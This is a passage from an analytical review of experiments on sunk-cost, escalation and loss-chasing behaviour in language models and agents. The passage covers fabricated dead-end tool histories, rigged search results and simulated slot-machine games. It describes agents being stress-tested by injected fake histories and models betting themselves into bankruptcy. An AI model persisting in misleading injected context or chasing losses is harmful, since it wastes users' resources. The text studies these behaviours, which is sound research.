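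One explanation Bose offers is that loss aversion, pride and anticipated regret have no direct counterpart when a model answers a written question, though a behavioural experiment can't establish this, as Bose notes. At least in these scenarios, the result also counts against the idea that gpt-oss-120B learned "Don't waste" from human writing and applied it too broadly.

### Why the prompts named the experiment and changed the story

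Training-data contamination, where a model was trained on descriptions of the experiment, can distort a test in either direction. The model may give the textbook answer, as o4-mini might have done with Staw's task, or it may repeat what human participants did and so appear biased.

If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, the model may be reproducing a result it has read about. An effect that also appears in a routine task is better evidence of an ordinary tendency, so naming the experiment in only half of the prompts helps to distinguish the two. Using a project that Bose made up tests whether the effect depends on memory of particular texts, because the model can't recall published answers about it.

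These changes had large effects in the conformity experiment. gpt-oss-120B followed the wrong majority only when the prompt named Asch's experiment. When it did, it gave the correct length of the line before going along with the majority, so it had not simply misjudged the lines. Llama 3.3 70B's conformity under the agreeable persona fell from 46.2% to 3.8% when it had to match invented strings of symbols instead of lines.

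Bose's test of framing suggests that contamination can go beyond memory of particular texts. The framing effect is people's tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. For gpt-oss-120B, the effect was 0.02 in the routine version of the textbook scenario and 0.62 when the prompt named the experiment. It rose to 0.79 when the prompt named the experiment but used an invented scenario. The model could not have remembered answers to that scenario, but it may have known what a framing experiment is supposed to show and acted accordingly.

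For sunk costs, neither the name nor the content made a noticeable difference. The condition with a routine task, an invented project and no persona is the most useful because it gives the model the fewest cues. The effect was also zero there, so the null result is unlikely to depend on memory of a particular study.

The model may still have recognised the general lesson. Warnings about the sunk cost fallacy are common in business writing, and a model could apply them to any story that mentions money already spent. Naming the experiment might strengthen the lesson, since the phrase "sunk cost" often comes with advice to ignore it, whereas accounts of Asch's experiment focus on the participants who gave in. A model that reliably applied the lesson would make the right choice for practical purposes, but it might fail when the prompt does not explicitly mention past spending.

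### Did the scenarios leave room for an effect?

Bose's scenarios describe continuing as having poor prospects and abandoning as more cost-effective. This may have produced a floor effect, in which nearly every answer falls at the bottom of the scale with or without a past investment. If the model always abandons when there is no past investment, and a past investment makes continuing only slightly more attractive, the model will still always abandon and the measured effect will be zero.

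Bose reports the differences between the continuation rates but not the rates themselves. The differences nevertheless suggest that the rates were extreme. Suppose that each version received 160 independent answers and that the model was equally likely to continue in both. Random variation would then usually produce a small difference, and an exact tie would be common only if the model almost always gave the same answer:

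| Chance of continuing, in both versions | Chance of an exact tie |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

Nine of Bose's twelve cells (75%) were exact ties, which fits a continuation rate of about 0.1% or lower. A rate of 99.9% would produce just as many ties but is implausible when the text recommends abandoning. Ties would also be common if the model always continued in some scenarios and always abandoned in others, though the wording makes that unlikely too.

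At such low rates, even a strong influence could be hard to detect. Suppose that a past investment multiplies the odds of continuing by about 4.3, whatever the starting rate. A continuation rate of 32.5% would rise to 67.5%, a 35-point increase that matches the human baseline, but a rate of 0.1% would rise to only 0.43%. In a cell of 160 trials, that smaller increase would raise the expected number of continuations from 0.2 to 0.7.

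Pooling the twelve cells helps a little. If the starting rate was 0.1%, a human-sized influence should produce about six extra continuations in total, but the differences Bose reports add up to four fewer, which is some evidence against such an influence. If the starting rate was 0.01%, the expected total would be less than one extra continuation, and the experiment could not have detected the influence.

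The result is still informative despite the floor effect. In the conformity test, gpt-oss-120B also started at 0% with an obvious right answer, and naming the experiment raised that rate. Naming the experiment had no such effect for sunk costs. The null result therefore shows that gpt-oss-120B does not reproduce the human sunk-cost pattern just because the experiment is named, and that a past investment does not make it continue despite an explicit statement that stopping is better. It does not show what the model does when the choice is close.

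### What a closer choice would reveal

The choice in the route-planning example is closer if the chance of success is higher. At 50%, finishing is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.5 million, the same as buying the supplier's program. A researcher could vary the chance of success from 30% to 70% and find where the model starts to prefer finishing. A forward-looking model would switch at 50% in both versions.

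Suppose the model switches at a 50% chance of success when the program was free, but at 42% when the company has spent $6 million on it. The past investment then has the same influence as an 8-point increase in the chance of success, so the bias is worth 0.08 × $3 million = $0.24 million. Repeating the experiment with past investments of $1 million and $20 million would show whether the bias grows with the amount spent.

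Exact figures create another problem, because a capable model may calculate the expected values. It would then switch at 50% every time, and the experiment would mostly measure arithmetic. Vaguer forecasts, such as a statement that the company's engineers disagree about whether the program will work, would require more judgement. But the model could then treat the $6 million as a sign that the company once had good reasons to believe in the program. To prevent that, both versions could state that the original plan was equally well researched and that the engineers made their forecasts without knowing what the company had spent.

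Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no could also reveal smaller changes. A model that always recommends stopping might rate continuing at 12 with the past investment and 5 without it. But a model could still answer 0 in both versions, so ratings work best when the choice between continuing and stopping is close.

### Other models and other wordings

Bose ran the sunk cost test on only one model, but cites a study of eight models that found a similar result. In that study, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (*Electronics*, 2026), Pagliaro tested eleven biases with pairs of control and treatment prompts. According to Bose, the sunk cost effects were weak to negligible in all eight models.

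Pagliaro also separated random variation between repeated answers from variation between wordings of the same test. Wording was the larger source of uncertainty for most of the eleven biases. Many effects that were statistically significant when the analysis counted individual trials were not significant in a stricter analysis that compared wordings.

More trials can't solve that problem. Suppose an effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and a study uses four wordings. The standard error of the average effect is then at least 6/√4 = 3 points, even if the researcher repeats each wording a thousand times. Bose's result is also limited in this way, because PsyAgentBench has one fixed textbook scenario and one fixed invented scenario for each experiment. The 160 trials in a cell therefore reveal little about how the model would respond to a different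 story.

### Benchmarks that seem to test sunk costs

A benchmark published two years earlier by Malberg and colleagues is sometimes cited as evidence that language models have a sunk cost bias. Its escalation test gives the model evidence that an earlier decision should have been different, and varies only who made that decision. The model then rates its intention to change course from 0% to 100%. Across the 20 models, the average score was 0.07 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, and no model scored above 0.17.

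*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) misreports this result. It says Malberg and colleagues found that models recommend continuing failing projects when sunk costs are mentioned, even when an expected value analysis favours stopping. But the escalation test does not vary the amount spent or whether the text mentions it, and it includes no expected value analysis. *CogBias* also wrongly lists sunk cost among the benchmark's 30 biases, and its reference list gives the wrong co-authors for Malberg's paper.

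In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B a sample of Malberg's tests, with 100 pairs for each of the 30 biases. The average shift between the two versions of a test, across all 30 biases, ranged from −2.7 to −7.7 percentage points. They report no separate result for escalation, so the paper does not show how sunk costs in particular affected the models.

Malberg's benchmark contains a test that comes closer, labelled mental accounting, which is the habit of treating money differently depending on its purpose. In one version, the model permanently loses an investment and decides whether to make the same investment again. In the other, it loses the same amount in an unrelated way and decides whether to invest as planned. The past loss and the new cost are the same in both versions, and only the connection between them differs. The test adapts a classic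 experiment in which people who had lost a theatre ticket were less willing to buy another than people who had lost the same amount in cash were to buy one.

GPT-4o scored 0.74 on this test, a strong effect in the same direction as in people, although the average across the 20 models was 0.13. This is the opposite of the usual sunk cost effect, because a loss tied to the investment makes people less willing to pay again. It resembles the early quitting that Heath described among people with fixed budgets. Unlike a lost ticket, however, a lost investment can be evidence that the next one will also do badly, so some of GPT-4o's reluctance may have been sensible.

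*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) does not test sunk costs either. It uses sixteen questions from cognitive psychology to test models from 2022 to 2024 for other biases. One question bears on the explanation from prospect theory. A model is asked to imagine receiving $1,000 and to choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. It is then asked to imagine receiving $2,000 and to choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between ending with a certain $1,500 and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure gain in the first and gamble to avoid the sure loss in the second.

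GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave this human pattern of answers every time, while Llama 3 70B never did. Gambling to avoid a certain loss is one proposed cause of the sunk cost effect, so at least some models have shown a tendency that could produce the effect. Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like humans, but answered questions about beliefs more rationally. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for the older Claude 2. Telling the models to act as rational investors reduced the human-like answers only modestly.

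Stronger models would be more prone to the sunk cost effect if it followed the trend for preferences, but less prone if ignoring sunk costs is mainly a matter of calculating correctly. The sixteen questions aren't enough to show which is true. Contamination is also a concern here, because Bini and colleagues based their questions closely on well-known published ones, and the larger models may have given human-like answers because they had memorized the published versions better.

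## Search agents that inherit a record of wasted work

A written scenario can mention a past investment in one sentence, but an agent partway through a task rereads a whole record of its earlier steps before taking the next one. That record may include a dead-end history, meaning steps on a line of work that cannot lead to the answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu tested whether such a history keeps agents from changing direction by giving each agent a record of ten useless steps, written to look like its own.

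### The Norwick Trials

Xiao and Yu built 200 small worlds for this test, each a collection of very short documents. A program wrote the documents by filling templates with invented names and dates, so a model could not answer from memory. In every world, four documents lead step by step to the answer, and another series does not lead to it.

One question asks which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The right route is:

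1. The event record gives the curator's delegation, that of the Halcyon Observatory.
2. The delegation record identifies the curator as Dagny Hollman.
3. Hollman's biography mentions that she left the observatory in 1951 and set up an organization in Harrowgate.
4. A founding record lists Hollman as founding director of Cobalt Laboratories, established in Harrowgate in 1951.

The answer is therefore Cobalt Laboratories. The dead end leads from the event's organizing committee to a person called Ilsa Kalvane, and then to an organization called Meridian Analytics, which has nothing to do with the curator.

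Agents have two tools. One searches by keyword and returns a title and snippet for each of up to three documents. The other opens a single document in full. An agent can make 12 calls across both tools and must then answer.

Before the agent starts, the researchers insert ten fabricated searches into its context, along with the results the search tool would have returned. In the Norwick world, the first search is for the organizing committee and the second is for Kalvane's biography. The first page lists the delegation record, so the agent can see a lead to the right route from the start. The ten steps do not count toward the 12 calls, so the agent can make as many calls as one that starts fresh.

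A long record might distract an agent regardless of its content, so Xiao and Yu also used a neutral history with the same number of steps and results per page and almost the same length. Its searches are about people and organizations in the same world that are irrelevant to the question.

An agent counts as having switched if at least one of its own searches returns a page on which most documents belong to the right route. An agent with no history has nothing to switch from, so in its case this means finding the route.

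### How much the dead end adds

Let p₀ be the switching rate with no history, p_N the rate with the neutral history and p_D the rate with the dead-end history. The total drop in switching then has two parts:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. The total drop was 76.5 percentage points, of which 13 came from having any long history and 63.5 were specific to the dead end.

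No other model came close to that. All nine models in the comparison switched every time with no history, and the eight others also did so with the neutral history:

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Drop specific to the dead end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
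| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The drop is statistically significant for every model except MiniMax M2.5, but for GPT-5.6 Luna it comes from only seven of 197 worlds. Xiao and Yu could not run the comparison on Claude Fable 5, because its safety layer blocks fabricated tool histories.

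They also tested histories of two and five dead-end steps. Qwen3-Next's switching rate fell sharply after only two, while the other models' rates fell slightly or not at all as the history grew.

### Is the record an investment?

This can reasonably be called a sunk cost effect, because the question, the documents and the remaining budget are the same in every condition and only the past work differs. Ten steps without an answer are also evidence that the line of search is exhausted, so a sensible agent should be more willing to leave it. An agent that stays anyway resembles a manager who keeps funding a project because of the work already done on it.

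But the history doesn't include the money or time spent on the ten searches, and the searches use up none of the agent's budget. The neutral history represents just as much wasted effort, since its ten searches also found nothing useful. The two histories differ in where the effort went, which is relevant to sunk costs, but they also differ in everything else the agent reads.

For instance, the dead-end history leads to an organization that could answer the question, while the neutral history names no candidate. An agent might answer "Meridian Analytics" without searching again. That would count as a failure to switch, even though the agent stopped working instead of persisting. Xiao and Yu report how often agents switched in this test, but not how many of the others kept searching along the dead end and how many answered at once.

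The instructions may matter too. The dead-end history ends with a request to continue the investigation "from where you left off" and then answer the question. Xiao and Yu say the neutral history matches the dead-end history's shape exactly, so it probably ends with the same request, but their printed example covers only the first two steps.

Even an identical request would have different effects in the two conditions. The dead-end history leaves an obvious trail to continue, from the committee to Meridian Analytics, while the neutral searches jump between unrelated names and leave no trail. An agent that merely followed the request would therefore persist after the dead-end history but not after the neutral one. Replacing the request with the bare question in both conditions would show how much of the drop comes from the agent following the request.

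A direct test of sunk costs would give every agent the same dead-end trail, possible answer and final request, and vary only the stated cost of the searches. Half of the agents would read that the ten searches had cost the client $5, and the other half that they had cost $5,000, with no refund in either case and no charge for further searches. Any difference in switching between the groups would be due to the amount spent.

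### Failed attempts can mislead without any investment

The remaining explanation is that language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, including bad ones. Several experiments have found this tendency when the model had invested nothing.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models reasoning problems with one or two incorrect draft solutions and asked the models to check each draft before writing a new solution. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong draft cut gpt-oss-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's accuracy stayed at about 88%.

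To study how the drafts caused harm, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. A program can compare the structures of different solutions. When models saw a failed draft, their solutions were closer to it in structure than the ones they produced from scratch. Explicitly warning the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the problem. The drafts came from a few strong open-weight models, and the models that read them had no earlier effort to recoup.

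Errors in the record also affected models' later answers in two other papers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that the more errors researchers planted in the record of a long task, the less accurate models were by the hundredth turn. This was true of larger models too. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. When the models chose wrongly, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time.

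Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran the closest parallel to Xiao and Yu's comparison. They paused Qwen3-8B partway through simulated household tasks and inserted one, two or three failed actions with their error messages. In a control condition, they inserted the same number of neutral turns of the same length. The state of the household and the number of remaining actions did not change. These were the losses in success rate, in percentage points, when they inserted the turns a quarter of the way through:

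| Turns inserted | Loss from neutral turns | Loss from failed turns | Extra loss from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

The loss from neutral turns rises steadily with their number, but the extra loss from failure does not. At the halfway point, the extra losses were 2.0, 3.0 and 2.9 points. If the agent treated failed turns as an investment, more of them should have a larger effect. However, the experiment measures success at the task, so it does not show whether the agent persisted with anything.

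These results make pattern continuation a plausible cause of the drop in switching, but they don't establish it, because none of the experiments offered the model a choice between an old line of work and a new one. They also differ from Xiao and Yu's results in one respect. Ten dead-end steps had no effect on MiniMax M2.5, so a model can read a long, misleading record without continuing its pattern.

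### Own work and inherited work

If agents persist to justify themselves, they should switch less when the wasted work is their own. Xiao and Yu tested this by summarizing the same dead-end steps in a short text before the question. One version presented the steps as the agent's own work so far, and the other as notes from a previous assistant. Both asked the agent to continue the investigation. This format used no fabricated tool calls, so the test could include Fable 5.

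None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in switching between work that was supposedly its own and work that was supposedly someone else's. For eight of them, the data rule out a gap of more than 5 points in either direction. The largest gap was Qwen3-Next's, which switched 8 points less when the work was supposedly someone else's, the opposite of what self-justification predicts. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance even before correction for testing many models. These findings fit those for o4-mini, which did not favour a failing division it had chosen itself.

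Yet a label of this kind had a large effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). Google's Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitudes of cities and could revise its answers after receiving advice. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the first answer was attributed to another model, the rates were 33.2% and 31.3%, respectively. Seeing its own answer also made the model more confident in it.

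The contrast may arise because Gemma had given those answers, while Xiao and Yu's agents had never made the searches attributed to them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that models trained as assistants respond differently to text they wrote themselves. When five such models read answers to the same 20 prompts, each predicted the next word with more confidence in its own answer than in any other model's. The models could also report, when asked, that someone had inserted words into their response. An agent may therefore process a fabricated history as foreign text even when the label calls it the agent's own work. In that case, the comparison would test two descriptions of inherited work.

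Another possible reason is that the search agents could check by opening a document. Gemma had little to rely on besides its memory, so its first answer was a natural guide to the second.

### When agents do the wasted work themselves

Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version with no fabricated steps. The agent searched from the beginning, but the researchers rigged the results of its first five searches to favour the dead end. From the sixth search on, the tool worked normally. The rigged searches counted toward the 12-call budget, so this time the wasted work left the agent with fewer calls.

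Many trials ended before the sixth search. Qwen3-Next reached it in 25 of 200 trials and switched in 24 of those. Opus 5 reached it in 199 and switched in 85% of them. Haiku 4.5 was the most persistent, switching in about half of the 76 trials in which it reached the sixth search. The other seven models switched in 78% to 99% of the trials in which they reached it.

Qwen3-Next's 96% is not comparable with the 23.5% it managed after a fabricated history, because the 25 trials behind the 96% may have been the ones in which it was already inclined to keep looking. In the other 175, it either answered early or used up its calls, and an agent that gives up early is not escalating its commitment. The experiment also had no control group whose first five searches returned harmless pages. It shows that most agents can leave a dead end they have followed themselves, but not whether the effort they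 had spent made them slower to do so.

### The fishing-net game

An agent in the search task loses nothing by changing direction, whereas a player who switches in the fishing-net game must throw away the progress made so far. Holton, Grohn and colleagues designed the game for people (*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, 2024), and Molinaro and colleagues later turned it into text for models (*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*).

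In each round, the player sees how much crab, octopus and fish is on offer and picks one. The net holds only one kind of animal, so choosing the same kind again adds to the net, and choosing a different kind empties it first. A full net scores one point. Offers drift from round to round and occasionally jump, so a good choice can suddenly become a poor one. In the text version, a net holds 33 units and the game lasts 300 rounds.

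Suppose a net contains 20 units of crab and needs 13 more to be full. The crab offer has collapsed to 2 units per round, while the octopus offer is 6. If the offers stay there, filling the net with crab takes another 7 rounds and starting again with octopus takes 6, so the player should switch and lose the 20 units. If the crab offer were 3 units per round, finishing would take only 5 rounds and the player should stay with crab.

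Holton and colleagues compared 30 healthy participants with a computer model that simulates many possible future offers and picks the animal likely to fill the net fastest. They measured each person's indifference point, which is how much better switching must be, by the computer model's estimate, before the person is equally likely to switch or stay. An ideal player's indifference point is 0, and a positive value means too much persistence. Participants persisted too much, and increasingly so as the net filled.

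Molinaro and colleagues ran each language model 40 times and compared the averages with those of the human participants:

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Only GPT-5 and Centaur have indifference points that differ significantly from the human one. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, gave up too soon. The table omits Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it hardly ever switched. It kept its first choice of animal for all 300 rounds in 30 of the 40 runs and switched once in each of the others. Molinaro and colleagues caution that the human data were public, so Gemini's training data may have included them.

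The indifference point accounts for how full the net is, but it can't separate past effort from other causes of persistence. The contents of the net are useful for as long as the player stays, and only the rounds spent collecting them are sunk, but the two normally increase together. To isolate the effect of past effort, a researcher could give two groups the same 20 units of crab, the same offers and the same number of rounds left, but let one group collect the crab in 4 rounds and the other in 10. A sunk cost effect would make the second group more reluctant to switch.

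Holton and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention. As people came closer to filling a net, the value of the alternatives influenced their decisions less and less, and this influence faded faster than that of the value of the animal they were collecting. In a separate task, they also became better at remembering where that animal's symbol had appeared on the screen, although this earned them nothing. People who focused more on the current goal tended to persist more. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, were less committed to their goals and did better at the game as a result. A player can therefore persist too long because they neglect the alternatives, even if they feel no regret about waste.

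Some models may persist for an even simpler reason, which is that they tend to repeat their previous choice. In their main experiment, Molinaro and colleagues had the same models choose which of six potions to brew and then guess the recipe. A failed attempt leaves an empty flask, so there is no partial progress to protect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still chose the same potion as on the previous trial 93% of the time, though only 7% of its recipes were right. People repeated their choice 54% of the time and got 40% of their recipes right. A recipe has at most 24 possible orders, and players get 144 free trials, so anyone who stuck with one potion and tried each order once would have solved it within 24 trials. Sonnet 4.5 was apparently repeating wrong recipes as well.

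Models chose nearly the same potions when they could see only the last 12 trials, so their repetition did not depend on a long history of effort. If Sonnet 4.5 behaved the same way in the fishing game, it would have stayed with its first animal whether the net was empty or nearly full.

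## Betting after losses in simulated gambling

Gamblers sometimes keep playing or raise their bets to win back lost money, which psychologists call loss chasing. The lost money is a sunk cost, so the behaviour resembles spending more on a failing project. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) looked for loss chasing by having language models play a simulated slot machine. The November 2026 version covers six models, all small or superseded: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI.

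### A machine that keeps 10% of every bet

Each game began with $100. In every round the model could bet or stop, and the game ended when it stopped or ran out of money. A bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times the stake, so the expected result of betting $1 was

0.3 × 3 − 1 = −$0.10

No system of bets can get around this. In a fair game, the optional stopping theorem guarantees that a player's expected final balance equals the starting balance, however the player sizes the bets or decides when to quit. (The balance must stay within some limit and the game must be sure to end, as in the betting game that *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* (2026) analyses.) On this machine, the expected final balance is

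$100 − 0.10 × (expected total of all bets)

and the way to maximise it is to stop at once. The results fit the formula. When Llama could choose its own stakes, it bet $570 per game on average and lost about $60.

Lee and colleagues tested the basic prompt with all 32 combinations of five optional additions, which told the model to set its own target, told it to maximise its reward, suggested that a hidden pattern might exist, gave the payout, and gave the win rate. The models therefore did not always know the odds. A model that doesn't know the payout and win rate could sensibly play a round or two to learn about the machine, but that would hardly justify 28 rounds, Llama's average with free stakes.

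### Measuring loss chasing

Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing with the ratio r of the bet to the current balance. For each loss after which the model bet again, they calculated

max(0, (r after the loss − r before it) / r before it)

and averaged the results. A fall in the ratio counts as zero.

Part of any rise in the share of its money that a model bets after a loss occurs simply because it has less money left. A $10 bet is 10% of $100. If the model loses it and bets $10 again, the new bet is 11.1% of the remaining $90, a relative rise of 11.1%. In games where every bet was fixed at $10, the average rise after a single loss was 10%, about what this effect produces. In games where the model could bet any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100, the average rise was 58%.

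The difference between 58% and 10% overstates how much the models raised their bets. Losing a larger bet shrinks the balance more, which raises the ratio of bet to balance even if the next bet is the same. A model that bets $30 out of $100, loses and bets $30 again has a relative rise of 43% in this ratio. A model that loses $50 out of $100 and then bets $30 has cut its bet but still counts as chasing, because its ratio rises from 50% to 60%. The measure also counts falls in the ratio as zero, which inflates it further. A very rich player who tossed a coin each round to choose between betting $10 and $20 would score about 25% without reacting to losses. Lee and colleagues describe the measure as exposure to risk after a loss, which is broader than raising the bet.

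When the models could choose their stakes, the ratio of bet to balance also rose by 28% after a single win. A win makes an unchanged bet a smaller share of the balance, so the models must have raised their bets even when they had not just lost.

People don't always chase losses with larger bets either. *Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) analysed over 10 million rounds played by more than 2,500 people in a commercial dice game. Players raised their stakes and were less likely to stop after winning, and the only sign of loss chasing was that they played faster after losing. But in the simulated roulette game of *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, participants became more likely to place a high bet as a losing streak grew.

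The models' written reasoning gives some further evidence of chasing. Lee and colleagues searched it for expressions such as "recover" and "win back". In five of the six models, these were 5 to 18 percentage points more common after losses with free stakes than with fixed ones. But a keyword search also picks up warnings against chasing. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1-mini notes the temptation to bet more after three losses and adds that doing so could use up its money.

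### Bankruptcy with fixed and free stakes

Every model went bankrupt more often with free stakes. Each figure below comes from 1,600 games:

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 bets | Bankrupt, free stakes | Average rounds, fixed | Average rounds, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
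| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Bankruptcy alone is a poor measure of loss chasing. Losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, but a single $100 bet can lose it in one. When Gemini could choose its bet sizes, about two-fifths of its bankruptcies (320 of 769) came from one large first bet, before there was any loss to chase.

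Free stakes also allowed larger bets, so bet size rather than choice could explain the difference. Lee and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini the same maximum bet in both conditions. In fixed games the model had to bet the maximum every round, and in free games it could bet any amount up to that maximum. Averaged over the three models, the bankruptcy rate was still higher with free stakes, by 7 percentage points at a maximum of $10, 37 at $30, 22 at $50 and 45 at $70.

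GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 40% of free games at the $70 maximum and in none of the fixed ones, although its free bets averaged only $21. Part of that gap arose because it declined to play 64% of the fixed games. Gemini played every game in both conditions, and its bankruptcy rate still rose from 20% in fixed games to 62% in free ones. In the free games it made smaller bets but about twice as many, so it bet a total of $282 per game instead of $188. Its bankruptcy rates within the first $200 of bets were 18% in fixed games and 34% in free ones.

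These games used the prompt with all five optional instructions. With the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any maximum stake, so being free to choose their stakes was not enough to bankrupt them.

### Choosing a stake once or after every loss

A model with free stakes can pick its first bet and can also pick a new one after each loss. Lee and colleagues separated these freedoms in an experiment with Llama:

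| Who set the bet | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| Llama, once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| Llama, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
| Llama, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

Letting Llama choose its stake only once made little difference, but when it could revise the stake every round, its bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85%, even though its average bet was slightly smaller. It kept betting after its first loss in every game that had one, and it played about 16 rounds instead of two. Continuing to play contributed more to its bankruptcies than the size of its bets.

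Lee and colleagues conclude that letting the model choose its stakes raises bankruptcy because it can set a new stake after a loss, which is when loss chasing happens. The experiment doesn't show how this choice leads to more bankruptcies. Llama may have raised its bets to recover its losses, or it may have kept playing because it could lower them. A player with $50 left has an obvious reason to stop if the next bet must be $50, but not if it can be $5. Asking for a new amount every round might also encourage another bet. A condition in which Llama could lower its stake but never raise it would help tell these explanations apart.

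In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) used brokerage records and experiments to show a similar gap between people's plans and their later choices. People planned to continue after gains and stop after losses, but then took their gains early and chased their losses. More of them accepted a risk when they could commit to their plan in advance. The parallel with Llama is loose, because Llama committed to a stake but never to a stopping point.

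### Targets that move

Lee and colleagues studied self-set goals mainly in a second game. In each round, the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles that lose money on average. For Llama and Gemma, the safest gamble had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake and the riskiest had a 10% chance of paying 9 times the stake, so both lost 10% of the stake on average.

Telling the six models to set their own target raised their average bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The increase was 16 to 33 percentage points in the four closed models, 4 points in Llama and nearly zero in Gemma. The models also chose the riskiest gamble more often. Telling them to maximise reward, without a target, did not change the bankruptcy rate in this game.

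A target is dangerous in a losing game because a player who keeps betting to reach it may go broke first. Suppose a player starts with $100 and continues until reaching T dollars or going broke. If the chance of reaching the target is p, the expected final balance is at least p × T. Because the game loses money on average, the expected balance can't exceed $100, so p is at most 100/T. The player therefore goes broke at least half the time with a target of $200, and at least 80% of the time with a target of $500.

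The models raised their targets during play in 48% to 50% of games when they were instructed to set one, compared with 11% to 17% when they were not. Those figures include phrases such as "reach $150" that may not have been goals. When the researchers counted only goals that the model had stated outright, the rates were about 25% to 37% with the instruction and almost zero without it.

Some of these new targets had nothing to do with losses. GPT-4o-mini, with $200, set a target of at least $500 to have "a substantial buffer for future rounds". Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, was down to $66 and wrote that it needed to gain at least $34 to get back to its starting balance of $100.

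Assigned goals can matter just as much. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines for up to 50 rounds. It played an average of 37.4 rounds as a poor person with $50 who should "take calculated risks", and 1.1 rounds as a rich person with $10,000 who should preserve wealth. Instructions given before any losses can therefore lead to long play.

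### Telling the models the expected value

Telling models the payout and the win rate reduced bankruptcies only slightly. Lee and colleagues compared prompts with the same number of optional instructions in four of the models. When models could choose their stakes, the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower with instructions that included both figures.

Stating the conclusion worked better. In a separate experiment with a $70 maximum, the researchers told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately would maximise it. Bankruptcy with free stakes changed as follows:

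| Model | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% |

The average gap between free and fixed stakes shrank from 22.0 to 8.2 points. Gemini and Gemma almost stopped going bankrupt, but Llama still went bankrupt in nearly half its games. The statement came close to telling the models to stop, so the improvement may have come more from following an instruction than from understanding the odds better.

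### How loss chasing differs from the sunk cost effect

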